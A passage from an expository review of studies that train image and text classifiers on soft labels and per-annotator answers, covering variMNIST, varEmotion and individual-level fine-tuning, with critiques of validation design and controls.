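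The Brier score, which gives less weight to rare answers, supports this explanation. On disputed MNIST digits, LeNet's score fell from 0.290 with the original labels to 0.281 with majority labels and 0.189 with soft labels, so softness accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement. On disputed synthetic digits, the scores were 0.334, 0.237 and 0.157, and softness accounts for slightly less than half. Soft labels therefore still improve the fit after correcting for relabeling, but a study that ignores relabeling can overstate the effect when the original labels are poor.

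Soft labels also made the networks less confident, mainly on disputed images. Confidence here is the average probability that a network gave to an image's label during the last five epochs of training. For LeNet on MNIST, switching from majority labels to soft labels lowered confidence from 0.99 to 0.96 on unanimous digits and from 0.96 to 0.79 on disputed ones. On the synthetic digits, it fell from 0.92 to 0.89 for unanimous digits and from 0.73 to 0.61 for disputed ones. Soft labels also made repeated runs agree more closely with one another.

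Pavlovic and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated this part of the study with the photographs that Collins and colleagues had labeled. They used four types of network, including a small vision transformer. Confidence again varied less between runs with soft labels, and the networks were confident on most of the photographs with little human uncertainty. The paper shows these results in charts, without measurements of fit or accuracy.

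### Soft labels made by a network

The original labels of Ambiguous-MNIST, which were machine-made, show that training on soft labels is not enough to make a classifier respond as people do. LeNet learned these labels easily. On images that divided people, its top choice matched the machine-made label 88 percent of the time but people's majority answer only 56 percent. Its confidence was 0.84 on images that people agreed on and 0.82 on images that divided them, so its uncertainty was almost unrelated to theirs.

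Pavlovic and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between a network's confidence in classifying an image and the share of people who answered "unsure" at least once for it. A strong negative correlation means the network is less confident about images that more people found difficult. For the network with two hidden layers, the correlation on the synthetic digits was −0.72 after training with human soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with machine-made soft labels.

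The comparison somewhat favors human soft labels, because the confidence values come from the training process. The "unsure" answers helped determine the soft labels, so a network could achieve a strong correlation just by memorizing its targets. The entropy of the human soft labels correlates at 0.76 with the share of people who were unsure, which is close to the network's result. The lower KL divergence on test images is better evidence that the networks learned something general about what makes a digit ambiguous.

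These labels came from one generation method, and other machine-made labels might do better, such as the averaged outputs of several networks. When Peterson and colleagues averaged their eight networks before any fine-tuning, the cross-entropy against human responses was 0.41, better than the 0.46 of the best single network. Every network they fine-tuned on per-image soft labels did better still, at 0.35 or less.

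### Accuracy on other datasets

In all three studies, soft-label training improved the fit to human responses, while accuracy rose on some datasets and stayed the same on others. Accuracy should change less because a soft label and the majority label from the same votes have the same top class, so a network that reproduced either one exactly would be equally accurate. Any gain in accuracy has to come from an indirect benefit, such as less overfitting, and the size of that benefit depends on the data and the network.

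A larger comparison shows the same difference between fit and accuracy. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) tested 14 training methods on six text datasets, using language models with about 100 million weights and LLaMA 3, which has 8 billion. Soft labels did better than majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. Eight of the ten exceptions were among the 26 combinations that used accuracy or F1, a score that combines how many items of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. The other two were among the 52 that compared the model with the whole response distribution.

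Some studies find no gain in accuracy. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained the language model BERT on HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Accuracy was 69.1 percent with both majority labels and soft labels. On posts that divided the annotators, it was 57.9 percent with majority labels and 57.7 percent with soft labels. However, on posts that annotators split between hateful and offensive, soft labels lowered the model's average confidence in its wrong answers from 0.710 to 0.648.

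Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot solve the problem and that researchers should collect labels differently. But part of the low accuracy on disputed posts comes from the majority labels used to score the model. Suppose 60 percent of people would call a post hateful and 40 percent would call it offensive. If three random people split 2–1 between those labels, there is only a 60 percent chance that the majority chose "hateful". A model that always gave the more popular answer would then match the majority label on only 60 percent of such posts, about the same as BERT's result. On these posts, a good model would score hardly any higher than a mediocre one.

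Soft labels can also make the fit worse on items that people agree about. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) studied 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. Soft labels largely preserved the F1 score and brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on disputed comments, but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models also did not reliably identify the disputed comments.

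The small number of votes may explain much of this. Three annotators will often agree by chance on a comment that would divide a larger group, which makes a model that correctly predicts some disagreement appear too uncertain. So few votes also limit how well any model can score at identifying disputed comments. The results from Arabic comments therefore don't show that soft labels harm predictions about clear cases, and Pavlovic and colleagues found no such harm with about six people per image.

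Two smaller studies also found a better fit without a reliable gain in standard scores. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), soft labels that included the intensity of each emotion brought a model closer to the annotators but did not consistently improve its yes-or-no decisions. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) compares classifiers of manuscript handwriting with an expert's probabilities. For regional styles, the Jensen–Shannon measure of distance from the expert was 0.290 with hard labels and between 0.188 and 0.204 with several kinds of soft target. But accuracy varied by 5.3 points between repeated runs of the same soft-label training. According to the study, a single run cannot establish a difference in accuracy of less than about 5 points. Most accuracy gains that other researchers attribute to soft labels are smaller than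 that, so they are credible only when they persist over many runs or on large test sets.

Soft labels can have a larger effect when majority voting nearly removes a class from the training data. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) deals with arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators often disagreed about whether a passage contained an implicit argument, and majority voting tended to label the disputed passages "none". With soft labels, the model found 70.6 percent of the implicit cases, up from 60.8 percent. The two versions also used different training objectives, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

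Training on soft labels can raise the detection rate for one class while lowering overall accuracy. Suppose a network cannot tell ten passages apart and so gives them all the same output. For six of the passages, 55 percent of readers choose "none" and 45 percent choose "implicit". For the other four, every reader chooses "implicit". A network trained on majority labels will predict "none" for all ten, because six of the ten labels are "none". The average soft label gives "implicit" a probability of 0.67 (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 1), so a network trained on soft labels will predict "implicit" for all ten. It will detect all four passages with the majority label "implicit", but its accuracy against the majority labels will be 40 percent, compared with 60 percent for the network trained on those labels.

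Keeping every annotator's answer can lower performance when the answer is more complicated than a single class. In *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (2024), Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues trained models to find the passages in a description of a legal problem that show which area of law applies. Several lawyers had marked passages in each description. With BERT, the F1 score for finding exact passages was 18.2 percent when the model trained on words that most lawyers had marked, and 11.8 percent when it trained on each lawyer's passages separately. With the newer model DeBERTa, the scores were 19.0 and 18.2 percent, but this difference was within the variation between runs. Lawyers may agree on the key words but start and end their passages in different places, which makes exact boundaries hard to learn from separate answers.

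The evidence is weakest for large models. Pavlovic and colleagues chose small networks and simple digits, and they warn against applying their results to natural photographs, medical images or language. Singh and colleagues trained only a small classifier on each set of features. In the larger comparison by Kurniawan and colleagues, LLaMA 3 accounted for fewer than half of the settings but for eight of the ten in which soft labels failed to beat majority labels. The researchers tuned the hyperparameters for the smaller models but used the defaults for LLaMA, so the failures may reflect poor hyperparameters rather than the model's size. On ChaosNLI and one of the hate speech datasets, LLaMA did better when trained on each person's answer as a separate example than on soft labels, and training longer on soft labels did not close the gap.

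## Fine-tuning on the pooled answers of a group

Soft labels differ from majority labels only when people disagree about an item, and standard image collections contain few items that cause much disagreement. On CIFAR-10H, Singh and Pakrashi found the most disagreement about deer and cats, and people's second choice was usually a similar animal, such as a horse for a deer. Ordinary handwritten digits are often clearer than these photographs. If researchers collected six answers for each of 20,000 digits, and 98 percent of answers were the obvious one, about 17,700 digits would get six identical answers (0.98⁶ is 89 percent). Most of the rest would get a single stray answer, so the researchers would learn very little about ambiguity from the 120,000 answers they paid for.

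Wei and colleagues therefore generated their own ambiguous digits. They reasoned that image changes that strongly affect a neural network often affect people too, so an image on a network's border between two classes might also divide people. They generated 20,000 such images, asked people what digit each one showed, and fine-tuned five networks on the answers.

### Two ways to make a boundary image

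The five networks had learned to classify MNIST digits from ordinary labels. They were a vision transformer (ViT), a small VGG, CORnet-Z (whose design borrows from the brain's visual system), a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a logistic regression model.

One method, uncertainty guidance, uses a single classifier. The designer picks two digits, such as 3 and 7, and sets a target p that gives each a probability of 0.5. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the classifier's output q:

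L = H(p, q) = −½ log q₃ − ½ log q₇

An output of 50/50 has the lowest possible loss, 0.69, while 90/10 has a loss of 1.20. (Wei and colleagues write the classifier's output first. With the definition of cross-entropy used here, that order would give every split between 3 and 7 the same loss, so they presumably mean the order above.)

The other method, controversial guidance, uses two classifiers and pushes them towards different digits:

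L = H(p₁, q₁) + H(p₂, q₂) = −log q₁(3) − log q₂(7)

Here p₁ puts all the probability on 3 and p₂ puts it all on 7, so the loss is low only if the first classifier is confident that the image is a 3 and the second is confident that it is a 7. Such an image lies between the two classifiers' boundaries, on the "3" side of the first and the "7" side of the second.

In both methods, the gradient with respect to the logits is q − p, as in ordinary training, but the program keeps the classifier's weights fixed and changes the pixels.

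### Keeping the images recognizable

The two-classifier method builds on work by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) in *Controversial stimuli*. They wanted to compare networks as models of human vision, but ordinary test digits were little use because the networks mostly agreed on them. So they started with random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise a score. In its simplest form, the score is the lower of two probabilities, the one model A gives to one digit and the one model B gives to another. The score is therefore high only when both models give their digits a high probability.

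This often produced images that people couldn't recognize. Two ordinary classifiers could confidently assign different digits to what looked like noise. Even a network trained on many non-digit images detected digits in such patterns. The images were almost always recognizable when one of the two models also represented what each digit looks like, for example by trying to reconstruct the image. Unrecognizable images can mislead a study of human disagreement, because people guess and their guesses look like real differences in perception.

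Wei and colleagues addressed this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in small steps. Theirs had trained on MNIST, so each step moves the image towards something that looks like a handwritten digit. After each step, the program also moves the image slightly in the direction that lowers the guidance loss:

xₛ₋₁ = D(xₛ) − γ∇L(xₛ)

Here xₛ is the image with s steps left, D is the diffusion model's denoising step, and γ sets the strength of the guidance (0.1 in this study, with 50 steps). The resulting image is a compromise between looking like a digit and achieving a low loss.

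The researchers added a second safeguard based on human judgments. In a separate experiment, 400 people judged whether generated images were digits. After excluding 124 who failed attention checks, the researchers trained a small network to predict the share of people who would call an image a digit. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the actual shares. The researchers used this network to help guide the generation and discarded any image it scored below 0.5.

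The images also had to meet probability thresholds on the original classifiers. For uncertainty guidance, the classifier had to give each of the two leading digits a probability above 0.4. For controversial guidance, each classifier had to give its intended digit a probability above 0.9. Images between 4 and 9 or between 8 and 9 often passed, while those between 1 and 3 or between 1 and 5 rarely did. The final set had 2,000 uncertainty images for each of the five classifiers and 1,000 controversial images for each of the ten classifier pairs.

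### variMNIST

The researchers recruited 400 people online, each of whom did 500 trials. They clicked one of ten digits for each image, with no time limit and no option for "not a digit". Ten of the trials showed ordinary MNIST digits as attention checks. The researchers removed the 154 people who got fewer than 70 percent of these right, which left 246 people, 116,715 answers and 19,943 images, or about six answers per image. They called the dataset variMNIST. (An appendix also gives 123,000 answers and 19,952 images, but the counts for each generation method add up to the lower figures.)

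variMNIST removed 39 percent of its participants, compared with under 1 percent for CIFAR-10H, which suggests that many people paid little attention. Ten checks cannot catch all of them. Someone who clicked at random on one trial in five and answered the rest correctly would still pass about 91 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement in variMNIST therefore probably comes from carelessness.

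More than half of the images had an entropy clearly above zero, so the method produced many images that divided people. But about half had an entropy near zero, even though the researchers had selected every image for being ambiguous to a classifier or for dividing two classifiers. People also took longer on the images that divided them (the rank correlation between entropy and response time was 0.55), which suggests they found these images hard and were not merely misclicking.

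It is hard to say how much more ambiguous these images are than ordinary digits, because the participants saw ordinary digits only in the attention checks. In Pavlovic and colleagues' study, people disagreed about 40 percent of the MNIST digits, but this is only a rough comparison because the study used many difficult digits and questioned people differently.

Wei and colleagues count an image as a failure if less than 80 percent of answers fall on the two intended digits. Otherwise, they count it as a success if each digit gets at least 10 percent and as a bias if one gets less. Successes and biases made up nearly 80 percent of the images. But with six answers, a single answer is 17 percent of the total, so one accidental click on the second digit is enough to turn a bias into a success.

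The success rate depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was above 35 percent for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3 percent for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. It also depended on the classifiers. When an image divided two classifiers, people chose the digit intended for VGG or CORnet-Z nearly 60 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for ViT and the MLP and 20 percent for logistic regression. Two classifiers can disagree because one of them is wrong, in which case the image may still be clear to people.

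A single classifier's boundary can also be in a different place from people's. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, tested this with 300 pictures that an image generator drew from text descriptions of a duck and a rabbit, blended in five proportions. People and eight standard classifiers judged the pictures. The classifiers switched from "duck" to "rabbit" at a lower proportion of rabbit than people did, and most of them switched more abruptly. A picture that splits such a classifier 50/50 would look more like a duck to most people. The gap was smaller for elephants and rabbits, so its size depends on the classes. Researchers therefore still need people's answers to find out which boundary images are ambiguous to people.

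### Fine-tuning on the answers

To make the group models, Wei and colleagues continued training each of the five classifiers for 16 epochs on an equal mix of MNIST and variMNIST. They included MNIST to keep the networks from getting worse at ordinary digits. They used 80 percent of the data for training and 20 percent for validation.

Wei and colleagues say in their appendix that they used PyTorch's standard CrossEntropyLoss function, but they do not say what the targets were. The function accepts either a single class or a full distribution. Single answers seem more likely, because the researchers later mix in one person's single answers and because MNIST has one label per image. The choice should matter little, since the average loss is the same either way, but labeling each image with its most common answer would hide the proportions. The code and data are public, so other researchers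 can check.

Across the networks, fine-tuning raised accuracy in predicting people's answers to variMNIST images by about 20 percentage points. The effects differed between networks:

| Network | MNIST accuracy before fine-tuning | Change on MNIST | Gain on variMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 97.2% | slight rise | among the two largest |
| VGG | 98.2% | slight rise | intermediate |
| CORnet-Z | 98.9% | no clear change | intermediate |
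| MLP | 98.3% | no clear change | among the two largest |
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | clear fall | smallest |

Logistic regression is the only one of the five without hidden layers. Each digit's logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the model has only 7,850 parameters and cannot represent features such as a closed loop wherever they occur in the image. It could fit the boundary images better only by losing accuracy on ordinary digits. The other four had enough capacity to learn the new images while keeping what they had learned from MNIST.

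The networks' uncertainty also became more similar to people's. For VGG, the rank correlation between the network's entropy and the entropy of people's answers rose from 0.08 to 0.74, and it also rose substantially for the other four networks. Fine-tuning improved accuracy at every level of human disagreement, including on images that people agreed about.

### The highest possible accuracy

A group model gives one output per image, whoever is answering. If 60 percent of people call an image a 4 and 40 percent call it a 9, the best single guess is 4, and it will be right for 60 percent of people. The highest accuracy that any group model can expect is therefore the average share of the most popular answer:

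maximum accuracy = (1/M) Σₓ max_c p_c(x)

Here M is the number of images and p_c(x) is the share of the population that would choose digit c for image x. If people agreed unanimously on half of the images and split 60/40 on the other half, a perfect group model would score 80 percent. The remaining 20 points would be due to differences between people, which only a model of the individual could predict.

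Calculating this limit directly from six votes per image overestimates it, because chance makes the leading answer look more popular than it is. When a population splits 60/40, the leading answer in a sample of six gets 67 percent of the votes on average, so the calculated limit would be 7 points too high for such images.

Wei and colleagues rely on accuracy and entropy correlation, which are not enough to show that a model has learned the proportions of human responses. A KL divergence or Brier score would be better evidence.

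### Why the starting point was so low

The rise from 0.08 to 0.74 partly reflects how the researchers chose the images. They made 6,000 of the 20,000 using VGG: 2,000 by uncertainty guidance and 4,000 by controversial guidance, which paired it with the other classifiers. The filter required two probabilities above 0.4 for the uncertainty images, which makes the entropy at least 0.67 nats, and one above 0.9 for the controversial images, which makes it at most 0.55. This determined whether VGG's entropy was high or low for nearly a third of the dataset before anyone had answered a question. People disagreed more often about the controversial images, so among these 6,000 VGG's entropy was probably lower where people disagreed more.

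Ordinary classifiers do better on images not selected in this way, where the lowest correlation Singh and Pakrashi found was 0.24. Those images differ in other ways too, but 0.08 is probably a poor guide to how VGG's uncertainty relates to people's in general.

Selection also lowers the starting accuracy. If two classifiers confidently assign different digits to an image, a person's answer can match at most one of them, so their average accuracy on that image cannot exceed 50 percent. Fine-tuning then teaches at least one of them which digit people choose. Some of the 20-point gain therefore comes from correcting mistakes that the researchers had sought out. Relabeling similarly improved the networks that Pavlovic and colleagues trained on the machine-made labels of Ambiguous-MNIST. Wei and colleagues compare the group model only with the base model. A third model, fine-tuned on majority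 labels, would have helped to separate the effect of these corrections from that of learning the proportions.

### Faces

The same research group repeated the approach with facial expressions in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They generated faces between pairs of six emotions: surprise, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness and anger. They used one classifier and no controversial guidance.

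They generated each face in two stages. A diffusion model first produced an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes an image, while the classifier guided it towards two emotions. A second diffusion model then turned the embedding into a picture. The guidance loss was the negative product of the classifier's output and the target. If the target weights two emotions equally, this loss depends only on their combined probability, so a 90/10 split gives the same loss as a 50/50 split. The researchers therefore had to rely more on filtering, which they also needed because the classifier did not guide the second stage. They kept a face only if its classifier score for each emotion was higher than the scores of 75 percent of the photographs in RAF-DB, a standard collection of facial expressions.

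Of 100 people recruited, 66 passed the attention checks. They gave 22,450 answers about 1,678 faces, or about 13 per face, and the researchers named the dataset varEmotion. People disagreed about nearly all the faces, which was not the case for the digits. Emotions are harder to tell apart than digits, but each face also appeared for only 200 milliseconds, so some people may have disagreed because they had not seen it properly.

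The researchers fine-tuned DAN, ResEmoNet and CLIP on a mix of two parts varEmotion to one part RAF-DB, again with CrossEntropyLoss. CLIP is a general image network, to which they had added a small classifier. Accuracy in predicting people's answers rose by 5 points for CLIP, 14 for DAN and 35 for ResEmoNet, while accuracy on RAF-DB stayed about the same. For DAN, the entropy correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.85.

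Deng and colleagues attribute the different gains to the networks' architectures, but a network may also gain more because it started out worse. The networks had been trained on real photographs, and one that initially did poorly on generated faces would improve a lot just by adapting to them. The 35-point gain therefore does not show that ResEmoNet ended up matching human responses more closely than CLIP did.

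### Natural images

Wei and colleagues also tried their method on natural images, using nine broad classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They applied controversial guidance to CLIP embeddings and generated pictures from the results. Natural images were easier to make ambiguous than digits, and the pairs that most often divided people included bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle.

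The classifiers here consisted of CLIP's image encoder with one linear layer on top, and fine-tuning changed only that layer. Group fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 4 points. Wei and colleagues describe the results as consistent with those for digits, where accuracy also rose, but by about 20 points. A single linear layer can only reweight the features that CLIP already provides, which may have limited the improvement. On faces, too, CLIP had the smallest gain, 5 points, and the researchers again trained only the part they had added.

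### What the validation images have in common with the training images

The validation results show that the group models can predict answers that were not in their training data, but the researchers do not specify whether they set aside whole images or individual answers. If they set aside a random 20 percent of answers, almost every validation image would also have been in the training set. If an image has six answers and one is in the validation set, the chance that the other five are too is only 0.03 percent (0.2⁵). The test would then measure how well a network predicts new answers about images it was trained on, which is much easier than predicting answers about new images.

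The correlations are high enough to make this worth checking. VGG reached 0.74 against about six votes per image and DAN reached 0.85 against about 13, whereas Kohli's samples of human votes needed 10 and 20 votes per item to correlate that well with the full set. The high correlations could have arisen without any overlap of images, because Kohli's items were all fairly contentious sentence pairs, whereas variMNIST ranges from unanimous digits to very confusing ones, and a wider range allows a higher correlation with the same number of votes. That explanation is less convincing for the faces, because nearly all of them divided people.

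Even if the researchers set aside whole images, the validation images are very similar to the training images. The same diffusion model generated both sets, the same classifiers guided and filtered them, and the same 246 people responded to them. A network could do well on the validation images by learning what this generator's blend of a 4 and a 9 looks like, without learning what makes real handwriting ambiguous. The MNIST results don't rule this out, because they measure accuracy against the original labels, not whether the network is uncertain about the MNIST digits that people find hard.

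A network could also achieve some of the entropy correlation just by recognizing which two digits an image lies between. People often disagreed about images between 1 and 7 and hardly ever about images between 1 and 8, so a network that gave every 1–7 image the same moderate uncertainty and every 1–8 image very little would have a positive correlation. Peterson and colleagues found that class averages gave roughly half the benefit of per-image targets on CIFAR-10H. A similar test here would swap the answers among images with the same pair of intended digits and the same most popular answer, then fine-tune again. If the correlation stayed near 0.74, the network would have learned mainly which digits people confuse, whereas a large fall would show that it had also learned which individual images confuse them.

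## Fine-tuning on the answers of one person

When half of a group calls a digit a 3 and the other half calls it a 5, a good group model gives each answer a probability of 50 percent. The same split can arise because half of the people always see a 3 and the rest always see a 5, or because everyone is unsure and chooses almost at random. A model of one person can predict that person's answers better than the group model only in the first case, where people differ consistently.

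### What a group distribution hides

For a single image, the entropy of a group's answers is the sum of two parts:

H(Y) = average of H(Y | person) + I(Y; person)

Here Y is the answer. H(Y | person) is the entropy of the answers one person would give if they saw the image many times and forgot it each time. The mutual information I(Y; person) is how much knowing who is answering reduces the uncertainty about the answer.

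The table compares three groups that all split 50/50. In the mixed group, half the people answer 3 on 80 percent of occasions, and the other half answer 5 on 80 percent of occasions.

| | Everyone is consistent | Mixed | Everyone wavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the group's answers | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy of one person's answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Information from the person's identity | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
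| Best accuracy of a group model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best accuracy of an individual model | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Two answers from one person agree | 100% | 68% | 50% |
| Answers from two different people agree | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An individual model can therefore score 50 points higher than the group model when everyone answers consistently, 30 points higher in the mixed group, and no higher when everyone answers inconsistently.

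Accuracy can miss differences between people. Suppose half of the people answer 3 90 percent of the time and the rest do so 60 percent of the time. The best guess is 3 for everyone, so the group model and the individual models all score 75 percent. Knowing who is answering still provides 0.06 nats of information about the answer, but only a measure that uses the probabilities, such as cross-entropy, would show it.

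### Asking the same person twice

If each person sees an image only once, all three groups in the table produce the same data. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) makes this point about numerical scores. The variance of an item's labels is the variance between people's considered opinions plus the average variance of each person's noise, and with one label per person we can estimate only the total. Chew and colleagues also separate a person's interpretation of an item from momentary fluctuations such as fatigue. They add a third source of variation, labeling style, such as a tendency to be permissive, which is stable but has little to do with how the person sees a particular item.

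Repeated answers can separate stable differences from wavering, as the last two rows of the table show. Vision researchers call this a double-pass experiment because observers see the same stimuli twice. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* explains that, because the stimuli are identical, any change in the answers must come from noise within the observer.

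*Modeling second-order boundary perception* used this design to evaluate models of individual people. Five observers judged 1,000 images twice, and the researchers fitted models to each observer's answers on 3,000 other images. For the two best types of model, the median gap between the model's agreement with the observer and the observer's self-agreement was 1 to 2 percentage points. The researchers treated self-agreement as the upper limit for a model, but a model can exceed it. In the mixed group above, a person's two answers agree 68 percent of the time, but a model that always predicts the person's favored answer is right 80 percent of the time.

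People often give different answers to the same question. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* reports that people who see the same stimulus several times vary their answers more than RTNet, a network built to imitate human perceptual decisions. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which people answered inconsistently about 25 percent of the time. At that rate, on questions with two possible answers, even a perfect model of one person would be right only 75 to 85 percent of the time, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across the questions.

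Some kinds of judgment are more stable than others, even within one person. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one reader's annotations of the same myths, made months apart. The reader divided each text in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The sequence of labels was much the same both times, but it started one step earlier or later. With only one reader, nobody can tell how common this pattern is.

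*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose several labels for each pair of sentences, and in 83 percent of responses they chose only one. The study concludes that much of the variation in labels lies between people rather than within them. That is plausible, but someone who confidently chooses one label today may confidently choose another next month, so measuring variation within a person requires asking them the same question again.

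Wei and colleagues and Deng and colleagues planned no repeated trials for their digits and faces, so their data cannot directly separate the two parts of the entropy, but they can provide indirect evidence. If a model trained on some of a person's answers predicts that person's other answers better than the group model does, at least part of the disagreement is stable.

### Individual models for handwritten digits

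Wei and colleagues made a separate model for each of the 246 people in variMNIST, their dataset of boundary images. Each person had given about 474 answers, about 380 for training and 95 for validation, which is very little data for a neural network. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* describes fitting a whole network to each participant as computationally intractable and adjusts only three confidence thresholds per person.

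Wei and colleagues started with the group model, which already predicted how people in general would answer, instead of training a network from scratch. They then trained it for 16 epochs on a mixture of data: half was one person's answers, a quarter was variMNIST and a quarter was MNIST. The person's answers shifted the network's predictions towards that person's, while the other data helped to preserve what it had learned about the group and about ordinary digits.

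The individual models were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the group model at predicting each person's answers. Accuracy rose for 241 people and fell slightly for five. All five types of classifier improved, with the largest gains for the vision transformer and the multilayer perceptron. Except for logistic regression, the gains were mainly on images with high human entropy. Individual models should help on these images, because the group model can already be right for everyone when people agree. About half of the images had an entropy near zero, so if the whole gain came from the other half, the gain on those images would be about 10 points.

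The improvement is surprisingly consistent for such small validation sets. A gain of five points means predicting about five more answers correctly per person. If individual fine-tuning corrected 7.5 percent of a person's predictions and spoiled 2.5 percent, chance alone would make about 10 of the 246 people score lower and leave about 10 more unchanged. Averaging each person's results over the five classifiers would reduce this noise and might explain the consistency. The researchers may also have kept the version of each model with the best validation score, as they did for the network that judged whether images were digits. That would make the individual models look slightly better than they are.

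### Validation images and controls

The description of the validation data raises a larger problem. Wei and colleagues write that they designed each person's validation set "to avoid overlap with the group validation set". If the group data consisted of only a training set and a validation set, each person's validation answers would have been in the group training set, and the group model would have trained on the answers it later had to predict. They may have meant that they kept these answers out of the group training set, which would have been the right precaution.

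An overlap would not automatically produce a personal gain. Group training does not record who gave each answer, so a network that memorized all six answers to an image still could not pick out a given person's answer. But the individual model may have trained on the validation answers again as part of the variMNIST share of its data.

The individual models also had 16 more epochs of training than the group model, and some of the gain may come from this. For each person, a control model could have the same extra training on someone else's answers. If it predicted the person's validation answers as well as their own model did, the gain would not come from learning how that individual answers.

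The closest thing to this control is an analysis in which Wei and colleagues used each person's model to predict everyone's answers. They used the results to group people into eight clusters by similarity, and found that models predicted people in the same cluster better than people in other clusters. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But they formed the clusters from these same predictions, so models would predict somewhat better within clusters even if the differences were random.

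The same analysis compares each model's accuracy on the person whose answers it was trained on with its accuracy on other people. This is closer to the control, but the models made predictions for the whole dataset, including answers they had trained on. A fair comparison would use only validation answers. Comparing people's answers directly would not help much, because two people who each saw about 474 of the 20,000 images would have only about 11 images in common.

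Even a real improvement from fine-tuning on one person's answers may not reflect a difference in perception. Someone who can't decide between a 4 and a 9 may usually click 9 out of habit, and the network can learn that habit. To measure the effect of such habits, researchers could adjust only ten numbers per person, one for each digit's logit, and leave the rest of the group model unchanged. Any further improvement from full fine-tuning would come from how the person responds to particular shapes.

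### Images made to divide two people

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues used individual models to make new images on which two particular people should disagree. They recruited 18 participants, split them into six groups of three, and paired each person with the other two in their group, which gave 18 pairs.

In the first round, each person classified about 500 variMNIST images, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each person's answers. They then generated about 180 images for each pair of people, using the same method they had used to make two classifiers disagree. For example, they might guide an image so that Anna's model classifies it as a 4 and Ben's classifies it as a 9. In the second round, both people classified the images made for their pair.

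The researchers counted an image as a success if the two people each chose a different one of the two intended digits. Successes were about 3 percentage points more common than with the variMNIST images, or about five extra images per pair. Cases where both people chose the same intended digit rose by 1 point, and failures fell by 4 points.

The effect on direction was larger. Among the successes, the share in which each person chose the digit predicted for them rose by about 12 points. If the models had learned nothing about how the two people differed, this share would be about 50 percent, because Anna would be as likely to answer 9 and Ben 4 as the other way round. If it started near there, it rose to about 62 percent. The starting point is uncertain because Wei and colleagues do not explain how they assigned a direction to the variMNIST images, which they had not made for particular people.

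Both effects are small in practice. If the success rate rose from 20 to 23 percent and the share of successes in the predicted direction rose from 50 to 62 percent, both people would give the predicted answers on about 14 percent of images, up from 10 percent.

The direction result is nevertheless better evidence of individual differences than the 5-point gain in accuracy. The images did not exist when the models were trained, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Extra training that improved both models in the same way also could not explain which person would choose which digit. Because the images came after the first round, the differences must have lasted at least until the next round.

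The higher success rate is less informative because the new images differed from the old ones in other ways. Wei and colleagues made the variMNIST images with classifiers that had not been trained on human responses, whereas the new images came from models trained on responses from both the group and the individual. The 3-point rise could have come from better predictions of what confuses people in general. The researchers could have tested this by showing each pair's images to the third person in the group, or by generating images with the models of two strangers.

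The researchers report p-values below 0.001 for both effects, and the direction result improved for nearly all pairs. But each person belonged to two pairs, so the 18 pairs are not independent. One person with unusually predictable habits could improve the results for both of that person's pairs.

### Faces and natural images

Individual fine-tuning produced smaller gains on other kinds of image. For faces, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned their group models on a 2:1 mix of one person's answers and the pooled answers, without adding ordinary photographs. Each of the 66 participants had given about 340 answers. The table compares the results with those for digits and for the nine classes of natural images that Wei and colleagues tested.

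| Images | Classifier | Gain from group fine-tuning | Further gain from individual fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Five types | about 20 points | about 5 points |
| Faces | CLIP | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| Faces | DAN | 14 points | 3.5 points |
| Faces | ResEmoNet | 35 points | 1 point |
| Natural images | CLIP with a linear layer | about 4 points | about 2 points |

Deng and colleagues report an average individual gain of 3 points, although the figures for the three networks average 2.3. Their validation sets held about 68 answers per person, so ResEmoNet's gain is less than one extra correct answer per person. They describe the validation split in the same ambiguous way as Wei and colleagues.

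Individual models helped less with faces than with digits, even though people disagreed about nearly all the faces and only about half of the digits. Much of the disagreement about faces may have come from inconsistency in each person's own answers. Someone who barely saw a face in its 200 milliseconds on screen might give a different answer the next time. But each person also gave fewer answers about faces than about digits, so the networks may have been less able to learn personal differences. Showing people the same faces again would distinguish between these explanations.

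For natural images, adjusting only the linear layer on top of CLIP cannot capture a difference between two people's answers if that difference depends on a visual detail missing from CLIP's features.

### A separate output for each person

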